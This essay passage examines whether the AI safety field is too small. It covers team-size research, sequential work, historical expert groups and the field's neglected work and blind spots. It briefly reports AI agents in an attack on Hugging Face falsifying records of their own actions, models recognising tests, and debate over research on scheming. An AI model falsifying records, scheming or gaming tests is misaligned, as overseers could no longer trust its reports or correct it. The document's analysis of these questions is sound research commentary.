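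A 2017 version of the study, *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, reports that disruption fell steadily as teams grew from one member to fifty, by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Solo authors were as likely as five-person teams to write a paper in the top 5% for citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% for disruption. Ten-person teams, however, were 50% more likely than solo authors to write a highly cited paper.

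Some of this difference arises because large and small teams do different kinds of work. To account for this, Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same person had written in teams of different sizes, and adjusted for subject. Nearly two-thirds of the effect remained. But the pattern was inconsistent in engineering and computing, the subjects closest to technical safety work. Researchers in those subjects publish mainly at conferences, and the data covered only journals.

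Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli disputed the main finding in 2024, reporting that larger teams were slightly more disruptive after allowing for the number of sources a paper cites and the number of citations it receives. Lin, Li and Wu replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (2025). They reproduced that result but traced it to counting citations over only five years. Small teams' work often takes longer to attract attention, and the original pattern returned when they counted citations over ten years or more.

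*Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, October 2026) contains a more serious criticism. Large teams cite more sources. The more sources a paper cites, the more likely a later paper that cites it will also cite one of those sources, which lowers the disruption score even if the paper was just as original. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted sources from large teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of solo authors, the pattern reversed and large teams came out as more disruptive. This held whether citations were counted over 2 years or 30, so the reply to Petersen does not rebut this result.

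Huang and Xie also proposed a new measure of disruption, which compares a paper with one source at a time and averages the results. On this measure, disruption rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new measure also distinguishes prize-winning papers from ordinary ones much better than the old score does. Papers that won Nobel Prizes had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for similar papers from the same decades.

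The new measure has its own problem, which *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (Lin, Yang and Wu, 2026) illustrates with a Nobel-winning paper from 1995. That paper reported creating a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, in sodium soon after another group had done so in rubidium. It scores −0.55 on the old measure, which suits work that extended a discovery, but +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel papers that the old measure classed as developmental, the new one classed 106 as disruptive. This happens because a little-known source can hardly ever produce a negative score, and most papers cite many little-known sources.

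Lin and colleagues also compared papers that cited the same number of sources, and found that teams were still more likely than solo authors to produce strongly developmental work. This answers part of the criticism, but it doesn't show that small teams produce more of the most disruptive work, which is the half of the 2019 finding that people usually cite in favour of small groups. Because both measures are in doubt, the finding is too weak to guide decisions about team size. None of these studies shows that adding an author to a paper makes it more or less original.

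Even if the finding were sound, it would have little bearing on the size of a field, because a field of 6,000 people could consist of 1,000 teams of six. The 2017 version recommends that funders support small teams as well as large ones. James Evans, one of its authors, went further in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* and in effect argued for more teams. He wanted funders to behave like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts, on the assumption that most would fail.

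The AI safety field already has many small teams, and it is unclear whether funding more would produce original work. Wu and colleagues found that small teams funded by leading government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones, perhaps because reviewers prefer safe proposals.

### Work that has to happen in order

More people can't speed up a step that has to wait for the one before it. Computer scientists express this as Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to work shared between people and AI agents. If a fraction p of a job can be split among N workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the job goes faster by a factor of:

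1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 90% of a job can be split among workers, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can finish it more than 10 times as fast. If only half can be split, ten workers finish it 1.8 times as fast, and the limit is twice as fast.

Working together also takes time. According to Brooks's law, a rule from software engineering, adding people to a late project greatly increases the effort spent on communication. A group of five contains 10 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other, and a group of fifty contains 1,225.

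The growth equation has no such ceiling. With a λ of 0.5, it implies that a field 10,000 times as large would make progress 100 times as fast, no matter how much of the work had to happen in order. Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes the related criticism that forecasts about automated research need to allow for how much research effort people can use at once, as well as how much is available.

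Nate Soares of MIRI thinks this is a severe problem for alignment. In *a note about differential technological development*, he imagines that alignment needs 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers could do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. The other 100 person-years form four chains of 25 years each. Extra people can't shorten a chain, so the whole project takes at least 25 years, whether the field has 200 people or 20,000. If AGI were 26 years away, a discovery that brought it two years closer would be fatal, even if it also completed all 900 person-years of parallel work.

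Soares made up these numbers to illustrate the point. He places theoretical work at the sequential end because researchers may need the right concepts before they can ask the right questions. He thinks that in the worst case, a new generation may have to grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone can complete it.

One commenter objected that his examples came from mathematics and theory, and that engineers can divide their work much more easily, as rapid wartime advances show. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows what a solution would involve, but that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody does. People who disagree about how many researchers work on alignment are largely disagreeing about the same thing. If methods that work on today's models will also work on their successors, much of the job is already engineering.

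The length of each chain is also fixed in Soares's model, although nobody knows how long a line of research will take or whether it will succeed. Suppose instead that each approach has the same small chance of succeeding in any year, and takes 30 years on average. If ten groups pursue ten independent approaches, the first success comes after about 3 years on average. This estimate is too optimistic for theories that need decades of groundwork, but even sequential work can benefit from more people if they try different approaches. Newcomers who join the most popular approach would add much less than those who start on a neglected one.

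Testing, by contrast, is very easy to divide among teams. One team can check whether a model helps with biological weapons while another checks whether it tries to escape, and neither has to wait for the other. It also helps to have several teams look for the same fault. If each has a 10% chance of finding it and they work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65% with ten teams and 88% with twenty. The gain is smaller if they all use the same methods, because they will tend to miss the same things.

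More people can also share the work of investigating an incident. After the attack on Hugging Face, thirty investigators could have read far more of the agents' records themselves than three did, and relied less on AI systems.

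## Have small groups of experts prevented catastrophes before?

Small groups of experts have helped prevent catastrophes, but mostly by getting larger institutions to act. Aschenbrenner cited as precedents James Chadwick, a physicist who worked on the wartime atomic bomb, and Operation Warp Speed. Four other cases provide a fuller test: the physicists who tried to keep nuclear fission secret, the scientists who warned that industrial chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, the World Health Organization (WHO) staff who coordinated the campaign against smallpox, and the astronomers who look for asteroids that might hit Earth.

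The hypothesis is that a small group can recognise a danger and persuade others to take it seriously, but that preventing it takes a large institution. Asteroid detection fits this hypothesis least well, because a small community did much of the protective work itself.

| Case | Who saw the danger early | Who did the preventive work | Who had authority | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Szilard and a few other émigré physicists | Physicists and journal editors, who held back papers | Scientists and editors at first, then the American government | Less than 7 years from the discovery of fission to Hiroshima |
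| Ozone layer | Two chemists, then a small network of scientists and officials | Regulators and chemical companies | National governments | 13 years from the first warning to a treaty |
| Smallpox | Everyone, for centuries | Up to 150,000 workers at a time, with at most 150 professional WHO staff | National governments | No deadline; the final campaign took almost 11 years |
| Asteroids | A small group of astronomers | Survey teams and a tiny NASA office | Congress and NASA | Unknown, but probably long for the largest asteroids |

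### The atomic scientists

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, thought of a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. If a neutron hit a nucleus and made it emit two neutrons, those could hit two other nuclei, and so on in a chain reaction of enormous power. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), Szilard was the only person concentrating on this problem for more than five years. In 1935 he proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind at the time.

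In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that neutrons could split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. Szilard, by then in New York, urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep further work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Badash (1986) found that the discovery prompted relatively little moral reflection among scientists.

Three other émigrés, Edward Teller, Eugene Wigner and Victor Weisskopf, helped Szilard press for secrecy. By early April 1939 they had won over most of the people they needed. Fermi had reluctantly delayed his own paper, and two prominent British physicists supported the plan. A laboratory in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers, had promised to cooperate.

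But Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris, refused. He and his colleagues thought a bomb was many years away, and they feared losing credit and funding to rivals who published first. A misleading news report had also made them think the secret was already out. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind the plan. Weart suggests they might have taken it more seriously if Fermi or another leading physicist had written to them.

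On 22 April the French team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research. Szilard's group had needed everyone to agree, so the plan failed when one team refused.

The émigrés tried again in 1940 to keep fission research secret and succeeded, with no help from the government. When Szilard raised the matter with the official uranium committee, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves. That June, Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin used his position on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before publishing them. Within a few weeks his committee controlled everything that American physicists published on fission. Breit had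 the standing that the émigrés had lacked in 1939, and secrecy was much easier to justify while the German army was overrunning France.

The censorship may have mattered. Fermi had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for use in a nuclear reactor, and he agreed not to publish the result. German scientists measured the same property, got it wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is the best evidence from the atomic case that a handful of people can do preventive work themselves. But the effect may have been small, since the Nazis decided in 1942 not to attempt anything like the American bomb project, according to *Are you really in a race?*

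Szilard had also worked with Albert Einstein to get the American government to support fission research. This eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which many of its scientists saw as protection against a German bomb. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, Wellerstein (2013) used the project's personnel records to show that it had 125,310 employees at its peak in June 1944. He estimates that making the bombs took about 485,000 people in total, many more than the peak because workers kept leaving. No more than a couple of thousand worked at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapon. Most of the others built or ran the huge plants that produced its uranium and plutonium.

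Szilard helped start the project but could not control what came of it. He was chief physicist at its Chicago laboratory from 1942 to 1946, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). In 1945 he and other project scientists petitioned the president not to use the bomb, but that August the United States dropped one on Hiroshima and another on Nagasaki. *Are you really in a race?* argues, more harshly, that well-meaning scientists sped up a dangerous technology because they wrongly believed they were in a race.

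In a report, Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis take the scientists' failure as evidence that only decision-makers can reliably affect decisions. Langosco (2022), who reviewed the report in *Linkpost*, was not fully convinced, but accepted the weaker claim that people who want influence need to understand the institutions they deal with. Breit's success supports the weaker claim. He had no power to ban a paper, but he knew that journal editors could hold one back, and he could ask them to do so through a respectable committee.

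### The ozone layer

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans because they were stable. That stability also lets CFCs drift up intact to the ozone layer, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. In 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs.

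Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives much of the credit for the ban to an "epistemic community" of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers from several countries. He describes such communities in general in the *Introduction* (1992) to the same journal issue. Their members have recognised expertise and share values, beliefs about what is causing a problem, standards for judging evidence and a policy goal. Officials who face a technical problem they don't understand turn to them for advice. The community's ideas are most likely to last if some members also hold government posts.

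In the ozone case, members collected evidence, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. Haas argues that they affected when the rules came in and how strict they were, but he doesn't claim that they produced the treaty alone.

Some members of the ozone group also helped to make the decision, whereas Szilard had to send telegrams to people who could ignore him. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Molina, Rowland and a NASA physicist, Robert Watson, as members, along with two senior officials at the US State Department. One of those officials, Richard Benedick, became the chief American negotiator.

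Critics think accounts like this leave out the companies. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, accepts that governments pushed industry towards safer technology. But he argues that ozone depletion could be solved mainly through technology, which gave companies a central role. A treaty could require countries to use fewer CFCs, but chemical companies knew far more than diplomats about what could replace the chemicals and how soon.

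Events in the United States give each side some support. About a year after the warning, Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest producer of aerosol cans, announced that it would stop using CFCs in them. By October 1978 the government had banned aerosol cans containing CFCs, although DuPont, the largest CFC producer, still refused to admit there was a problem (NJIT's *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* gives this chronology). So scientists could persuade a government to act against the wishes of the main manufacturer. But CFCs were easy to replace in spray cans, where other propellants and simple pumps could do the job. Replacing them in refrigerators was harder and depended much more on the chemical companies.

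On either account, this case fits the hypothesis well. A small network explained the danger and shaped the rules, and governments and companies then had to change what whole industries produced.

### Smallpox

The danger of smallpox was already known in 1966, when governments voted for a ten-year campaign to eradicate it. The disease was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year in 31 countries and territories. A small group of WHO staff coordinated the campaign.

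The WHO's official history describes that group in *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980*. The WHO had at most 150 professional staff on the programme in any year, including consultants, and no more than six of them were at its headquarters in Geneva. They helped guide as many as 150,000 workers in more than 50 countries. The WHO could not order governments to take part, so its staff had to persuade them, sometimes by going directly to heads of state.

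Besides mass vaccination, teams looked for new smallpox cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. This was effective because smallpox usually spread slowly, with 10 to 14 days between one set of cases and the next. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in October 1977.

The Geneva unit's work suffered because it had so few staff. The unit asked for more people, but senior officials refused, partly because member countries wanted to keep headquarters small. As the programme progressed, the unit's professional staff spent 50 to 70% of their time travelling. According to the official history, the work that suffered included field studies of how the disease spread, demonstrations of how to contain it, and visits to possible donors, and more staff for these tasks would "almost certainly" have shortened the campaign. Some of the people who wrote the history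 had run the unit and had an interest in saying so, but the judgement is plausible.

Another chapter, *Lessons and Benefits*, gives a rough before-and-after comparison. From 1959 to 1966 the WHO had the same goal, but at most one medical officer at headquarters and four or five in the field worked on smallpox, too few to have any significant impact, according to the chapter. The number rose to 50 in 1967 and later passed 100. The WHO also began providing much more money in 1967, and vaccination methods improved, so the extra staff were not the only reason for the later success.

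Bhattacharya and Campani (2020), in *Re-assessing the Foundations*, object that such histories undervalue what happened before 1967. The Soviet Union had proposed the worldwide campaign in 1958 and offered 25 million doses of vaccine, and national programmes had already made significant progress. They especially criticise accounts by American participants in which a handful of visionaries taught the rest of the world what to do. In India, for example, the central and state governments kept firm control of vaccination and the search for cases.

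Their criticism strengthens the case for large institutions. The WHO staff were essential as coordinators, but they could not have vaccinated whole countries, and they had no authority over the governments that could. Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal host, patients had an obvious rash, and one dose of a heat-stable vaccine gave long-lasting protection. Even with those advantages, the campaign at its peak needed a thousand field workers for every WHO professional.

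### Asteroids

The search for dangerous asteroids has always involved few people. David Morrison, a NASA scientist and one of the first to work on the problem, once said that on a typical night more people were serving at a local McDonald's than were scanning the skies for these asteroids. According to Astronomy's *Watching over the night* (2004), this was no longer true by then, but there were still few search teams.

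In 1998 Congress told NASA to search for asteroids more than a kilometre across, roughly the size that could cause a global catastrophe. Astronomy (2025) reports that astronomers then knew of about 200, about 20% of the total. By 2011 they had found 93%, according to JPL's *WISE Finds Fewer Asteroids near Earth* (2011). NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 and estimates that about 50 remain, so about 95% have been found.

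Coefficient Giving concludes that finding the large asteroids removed much of the estimated risk. Giant impacts are very rare, but they could kill so many people that they account for most of the expected deaths from asteroids. Astronomers found that none of the 911 large asteroids known in 2011 would threaten the Earth in the next few centuries. This greatly reduced the chance that a large asteroid was on its way undetected, although it didn't make the Earth physically safer, since the asteroids they found were never going to hit it.

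This is why asteroids fit the hypothesis worst. A small community raised the alarm and also did most of the searching for the largest asteroids. It still needed Congress to set the goal and NASA to pay for telescopes, but it needed nothing on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the smallpox campaign.

Progress on smaller asteroids has been much slower. In 2005 Congress set a goal of finding 90% of those at least 140 metres across by 2020. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) reports that 24% had been found by September 2014 and about 45% by April 2025. At that rate, NASA would not reach 90% until about 2048. One such asteroid passed inside the Moon's orbit in 2020, and astronomers discovered it only after it had gone past. If it had hit Earth, it could have levelled buildings more than 20 kilometres from the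 point of impact.

The office responsible for planetary defence had one full-time civil servant in May 2025. Since 2016 it has averaged about 4.5 full-time equivalents across seven or eight mostly part-time employees, though it also pays for survey teams elsewhere. The Office of Inspector General says that staffing and budget problems have kept the planetary defence office from making concrete long-range plans.

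More staff alone would not find the missing asteroids, because many are too dark for telescopes on the ground or hidden in the Sun's glare. NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to detect their heat. It will cost about $1.6 billion, or 39 times the 2025 budget of NASA's search programme. Funding shortages delayed its launch, which is now expected in September 2027, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*. The telescope may need 10 to 12 years to reach the 90% goal.

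Stopping an asteroid would also take a large institution. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit, which showed that deflection was possible. But The Washington Times (2026) reports that nobody has a spacecraft ready to do this in an emergency. A small group can therefore be enough to find the largest asteroids, but finding most of the others and deflecting any of them requires a large institution.

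Finding the large asteroids suited a small group because each discovery stays useful for a long time. Once astronomers have worked out an asteroid's orbit, they can often rule out a collision for a century or more. But AI researchers who test a model have to start again when a company releases the next one.

### Limits of the comparison

Four cases can't show how often small groups succeed. People remember dramatic warnings that proved right and campaigns that ended well, and they forget experts who raised false alarms or were ignored. Szilard, for example, is cited because of how his story ended. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents a study by Katja Grace, who wanted to check whether he had foreseen nuclear weapons and reduced the danger, as people who cite him often assume.

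It is easy to find less successful efforts related to the famous successes. In the 1960s, the WHO also had a larger programme to eradicate malaria, but it ran into major problems and the disease is still widespread. After the Montreal Protocol, many negotiators and campaigners moved on to climate change and expected a similar success. Scientists had again identified the danger and governments again signed a treaty, but the Kyoto Protocol achieved far less.

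The people involved have also written much of the history. Former leaders of the smallpox programme helped write its official account. Bhattacharya and Campani show that two of them later disagreed about whether the WHO's director-general had supported eradication or tried to derail it. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015) describes the contributors to a collection on the Montreal Protocol as "intimately involved" in protecting the ozone layer or the climate. Participants know things that nobody else does, but they may overestimate how much their own decisions mattered.

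AI also differs from most of these cases because the companies that create the hazard employ many of the people guarding against it. Asteroids are a natural hazard, and WHO staff did not work for anyone who profited from smallpox. CFC manufacturers stood to lose money, but the scientists on the ozone list worked mainly for universities and public bodies, so DuPont could not fire them or decide what data they saw.

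The Manhattan Project is the closest parallel, since it employed Szilard and others who opposed using the bomb. They failed to prevent its use, which is a discouraging precedent for safety staff who hope to overrule their employer. But they worked under military secrecy in wartime, for a government that answered to no regulator. AI company staff can resign, speak to journalists and ask a government to restrain their employer, and some have done all three.

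## What is lost when so few people work on the problem?

The WHO unit that coordinated the smallpox campaign succeeded, but it had so few professionals that it neglected useful work. The AI safety field has a similar problem. Some jobs are done by almost nobody, and researchers seldom check one another's results. Critics also think a small community whose members mostly know each other will miss its own mistakes and have few allies when it asks politicians to act.

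### Work left undone

One pessimist in the field argued in 2026 that a world seriously trying to solve alignment would look like the Apollo programme, in which engineers worked out minute details, ran one simulation after another and planned for remote possibilities. In our world, the pessimist wrote, capabilities research gets more than 100 times as much investment as safety, and companies drop safety commitments that become hard to keep. Every frontier company with an alignment plan wants to use AI to solve the problem, although nobody knows whether that will work. The pessimist concluded that the chance of extinction on the present course is at least 25%.

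The argument relied partly on a scorecard that gave every company failing grades in almost every category. Grades are less uniform in the Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), where only xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The two sets of graders used different criteria, so this doesn't show that the other companies have improved.

Much of the complaint is about how seriously companies take the danger, and hiring more researchers would not make chief executives keep their promises. But planning for remote possibilities takes a lot of skilled work, and several areas of the field have hardly anyone to do it.

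Advocacy is one of the things lost. In 2025 the head of an American advocacy group searched organisations' websites and LinkedIn for people working on AI governance in the United States. The search found the equivalent of about 56 full-time advocates and about 203 researchers, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The group's head had an interest in the result, since most of the field's big funders had refused to support the group. The count left out the group's own ten staff, who seemed likely to lose their jobs soon.

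The case for changing the ratio of researchers to advocates is that policy research does little good until somebody takes it to lawmakers. On a building site with one carpenter and five surveyors, a sixth surveyor adds little, but a second carpenter could almost double the number of houses built. Researchers do some persuading themselves, but even if they all spent a tenth of their time on it and did it half as well as full-time advocates, there would still be nearly three researchers for every advocate.

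Nobody appears to have repeated the count since. The closest recent figures cover lobbying as a whole. In *Generative Influence*, a report for the campaign group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O’Grady (2026) searched disclosure forms and found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, about a quarter of the total, worked on AI issues in 2025, up from 1,332 in 2022. Many had more than one client, and corporations and their trade groups were the clients in 82% of lobbyist-client pairings.

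Comparing 56 advocates with 3,570 lobbyists would exaggerate the imbalance. The lobbyists also work on other issues, the search that found them covered data centres and self-driving cars, and not every company that lobbies on AI is trying to block safety rules. But with so many lobbyists in Washington, an industry is unlikely to miss a bill that affects it, while a few dozen advocates might.

People with security experience are scarce too. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI security*, most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little practical experience of security. The shortage is worst in infrastructure security, hardware and verification (checking what others are building and running on their chips). Verification matters even to people who have given up on solving alignment in time. Bensinger's proposed ban on smarter-than-human AI would depend on governments being able to confirm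 that other countries were obeying it, and somebody has to design the tools for that.

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, one of Anthropic's early security staff recalls that the company's security team had two people in 2022, both part-time. Frontier companies now have whole security departments, but most security professionals still don't see AI safety as their subject. *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care* reports that most of them strongly identify only with protecting AI systems from outside attackers. They are less likely to see it as their job to stop a capable system from escaping human control or to enforce limits on dangerous abilities.

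A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that a bigger field would help, because newcomers might not take the neglected jobs. Many choose mechanistic interpretability, a popular research area. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes a partly comic explanation that two academics gave in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the enthusiasm for this research misguided and attributes it to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. If much of the extra work is marginal, doubling it would leave the field just as short of advocates and hardware engineers.

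The sceptic is right that growth alone won't fill the gaps, but moving existing researchers into the neglected jobs won't fill all of them either. 80,000 Hours thinks it is much easier for a security expert to learn about AI than for an AI specialist to become good at security. Research also tends to attract people who like working alone for long hours, whereas advocacy suits people who enjoy meeting strangers. The field will therefore have to recruit some security experts and advocates from outside, which will make it larger as well as change its mix of people.

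### Checking results and replacing people

Safety claims need unusually careful checking. A developer can prove that a model can write software by demonstrating it, but to show that the model will never help someone build a weapon, the developer has to rule out every way of persuading it to. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) points out that a 99.9% success rate might be excellent in most of AI, but the other 0.1% could include a catastrophe. Models can also recognise tests, so a good result can mislead.

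Navaie reviewed ten alignment papers and found that none cited a replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This was a pilot for a larger study, and Navaie judged all the papers alone. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The method also misses checks published after the paper came out. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations in some detail.

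When somebody proposes a new encryption algorithm, other experts usually spend two to five years trying to break it before anyone relies on it. This requires enough people who understand the algorithm but didn't help design it. If only five people understand a problem in AI safety and three of them write a paper on it, two are left to check the paper, and they have their own work to do. They may also be friends of the other three or depend on the same funder. 80,000 Hours warns security experts who join the field that they may get little feedback, because their colleagues often lack the experience to give it.

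A larger field would have more people who could check results, but they would not necessarily do so. Machine learning as a whole has far more researchers, and Navaie finds that independent verification is limited there too. Researchers get more credit for a new result than for confirming an old one. Funders and conferences would have to reward checking, whatever the size of the field.

Small teams also suffer more when somebody leaves. If each expert has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, a project with one expert has a 20% chance of losing all its expertise within a year. With three experts the chance is less than 1%, provided they decide independently. Sometimes they don't, as when both leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team left. Many of the organisations on McAleese's list are small enough to lose a research programme through one or two resignations. The few specialists in rogue deployments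 whom Chaver found would also be hard to replace.

These dangers are hard to see from outside while things are going well. A field with no spare people can publish as much per person as a field with plenty, and may even publish more, because nobody spends time checking results or learning a colleague's job. The difference appears when a result turns out to be wrong or several experts leave at once.

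### Shared blind spots

Frequent checking would still miss some mistakes if the checkers shared the researchers' assumptions. People in the field have worried about this. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 experts on behalf of the research organisation FAR.AI between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what the field had got wrong. Common answers were that it relied too heavily on theoretical argument, was too insular and did not think independently enough. Some experts thought the field had put people off with strange or extreme views, or had encouraged a race by supporting the leading companies.

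The interviews are only suggestive of views across the field, because McLean picked people partly for their range of opinion and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from MIRI took part, although many respondents criticised it. McLean found more disagreement than expected. Seven respondents thought the first human-level AI would closely resemble current language models, and four thought it would be quite different. Seven at least partly accepted the usual story in which a misaligned AI system takes over, while two explicitly rejected it.

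Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how the AI safety community could come to share an outlook. They examine its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They imagine a student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about AI smarter than people, and decides to work on reducing risks from AI. The student takes a job at a technology company and spends evenings reading research on the community's forums, by which point the same community has provided the student's friends, choice of career and reading.

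The student's beliefs may still be true. Medical students also learn from the profession that will employ them, but doctors can compare what they learned with what happens to their patients. Nobody has yet observed a superintelligent system. When the evidence is this indirect, people have to rely more on each other's judgement, so it matters more if they all learned to judge in the same place.

Research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, may be an example. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes, when researchers were too ready to see what they hoped for. It argues that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers claiming to find scheming. These authors belong to a close community that expects very powerful AI soon, and sincere worry may lead them to read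 too much into a model's behaviour. The paper does not claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future systems.

The worried researchers have since gained some support, because some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified records of their own actions outside any experiment designed to provoke scheming. That does not make the earlier experiments sound. A field that expects bad behaviour still needs people who look for more mundane explanations of the same results.

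The field's publishing habits make such criticism less likely. Many safety researchers post their work on LessWrong or preprint servers and never submit it to a conference. Transformer reports that David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons researchers outside universities give for this, including "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." University researchers who study language models complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods. 80,000 Hours has noticed the same problem in security, where some AI safety leaders don't realise that their ideas overlap with established work.

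Frontier companies also restrict criticism by vetting their researchers' papers. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. The employee said this discouraged researchers from starting some projects. Recruiting more people into the same companies would not remove this restriction.

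But insularity has advantages. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. People who know each other can share their work sooner, and if they trust each other, they can discuss a dangerous flaw before anyone has fixed it. A field that doubled in a year would lose some of these advantages, because specialised knowledge and trust take time to build.

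Newcomers might also change what the field works on. AI safety could end up like security, where many professionals protect companies' AI products from ordinary attacks but few prepare for the worst cases. If "AI safety" came to cover every harm a chatbot can do, the field could triple in size without adding anyone who works on loss of control.

The long quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics is partly about this. AI ethics deals mainly with harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions about people. Some of its researchers say that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from those harms, while many on the safety side fear that focusing on present harms diverts them from the risk of extinction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences and found that 83% of collaborations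 were between authors on the same side. The links between the two sides depended on few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 200 best-connected authors, about 4% of the network, the share of same-side collaborations rose to 90%.

The division may be less sharp than these percentages suggest. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by the keywords in their papers, and about half of those with two or more papers had used keywords from both sides. The two groups also share technical problems. Ethics researchers want to explain a model's decision to the person it affects, and interpretability researchers want to explain it to the model's developers. Safety researchers would lose little by sharing methods with ethics researchers, and doing so would expose their work to people with different assumptions.

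Safety research is already opening up to outsiders, since most of the recent growth in safety papers at the leading conferences came from people with no visible link to the dedicated organisations. It isn't clear whether these newcomers are challenging the field's assumptions or just adding to its most popular topics.

### Weak public support

In April 2026, Transformer's essay *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that isolation had also made the field politically weak. ("Normies" is slang for ordinary people.) The essay says the field developed around the belief that a small group of very clever people, with enough money and computing power, could save the world without anyone's permission. Its members took their case to executives and to the policymakers they could reach directly, and made little effort to persuade the public.

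Industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals then took over the public argument. Leading the Future, a network of campaign funds backed by AI executives and investors, says it has raised $140 million to support the industry. In March 2026, by contrast, a protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, and passers-by would not have understood many of the placards.

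The next month somebody threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about extinction from AI. The essay suggests that this may have been a foreseeable result of frightening people before building a movement through which they could act peacefully. A single attack is poor evidence for that, and large, well-organised movements have had violent supporters too.

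The field's early members kept quiet because they feared that if they explained how powerful AI could become, somebody would rush to build it. Their fear was reasonable, since *Superintelligence* became a bestseller and helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. But OpenAI's founders were technology executives and researchers, whom a discreet campaign would have tried to reach anyway. Private warnings may therefore start a race as easily as public ones. Silence can no longer prevent a race, because companies and governments are already racing openly.

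The fear of polarisation has held up better. If one party adopts a cause, the other may start to oppose everything connected with it, including measures it might once have accepted. In climate policy, for example, some opponents of fossil fuels have fought carbon-capture projects that other climate groups support. An AI safety movement identified with one party could lose the support of half of Congress before proposing a bill.

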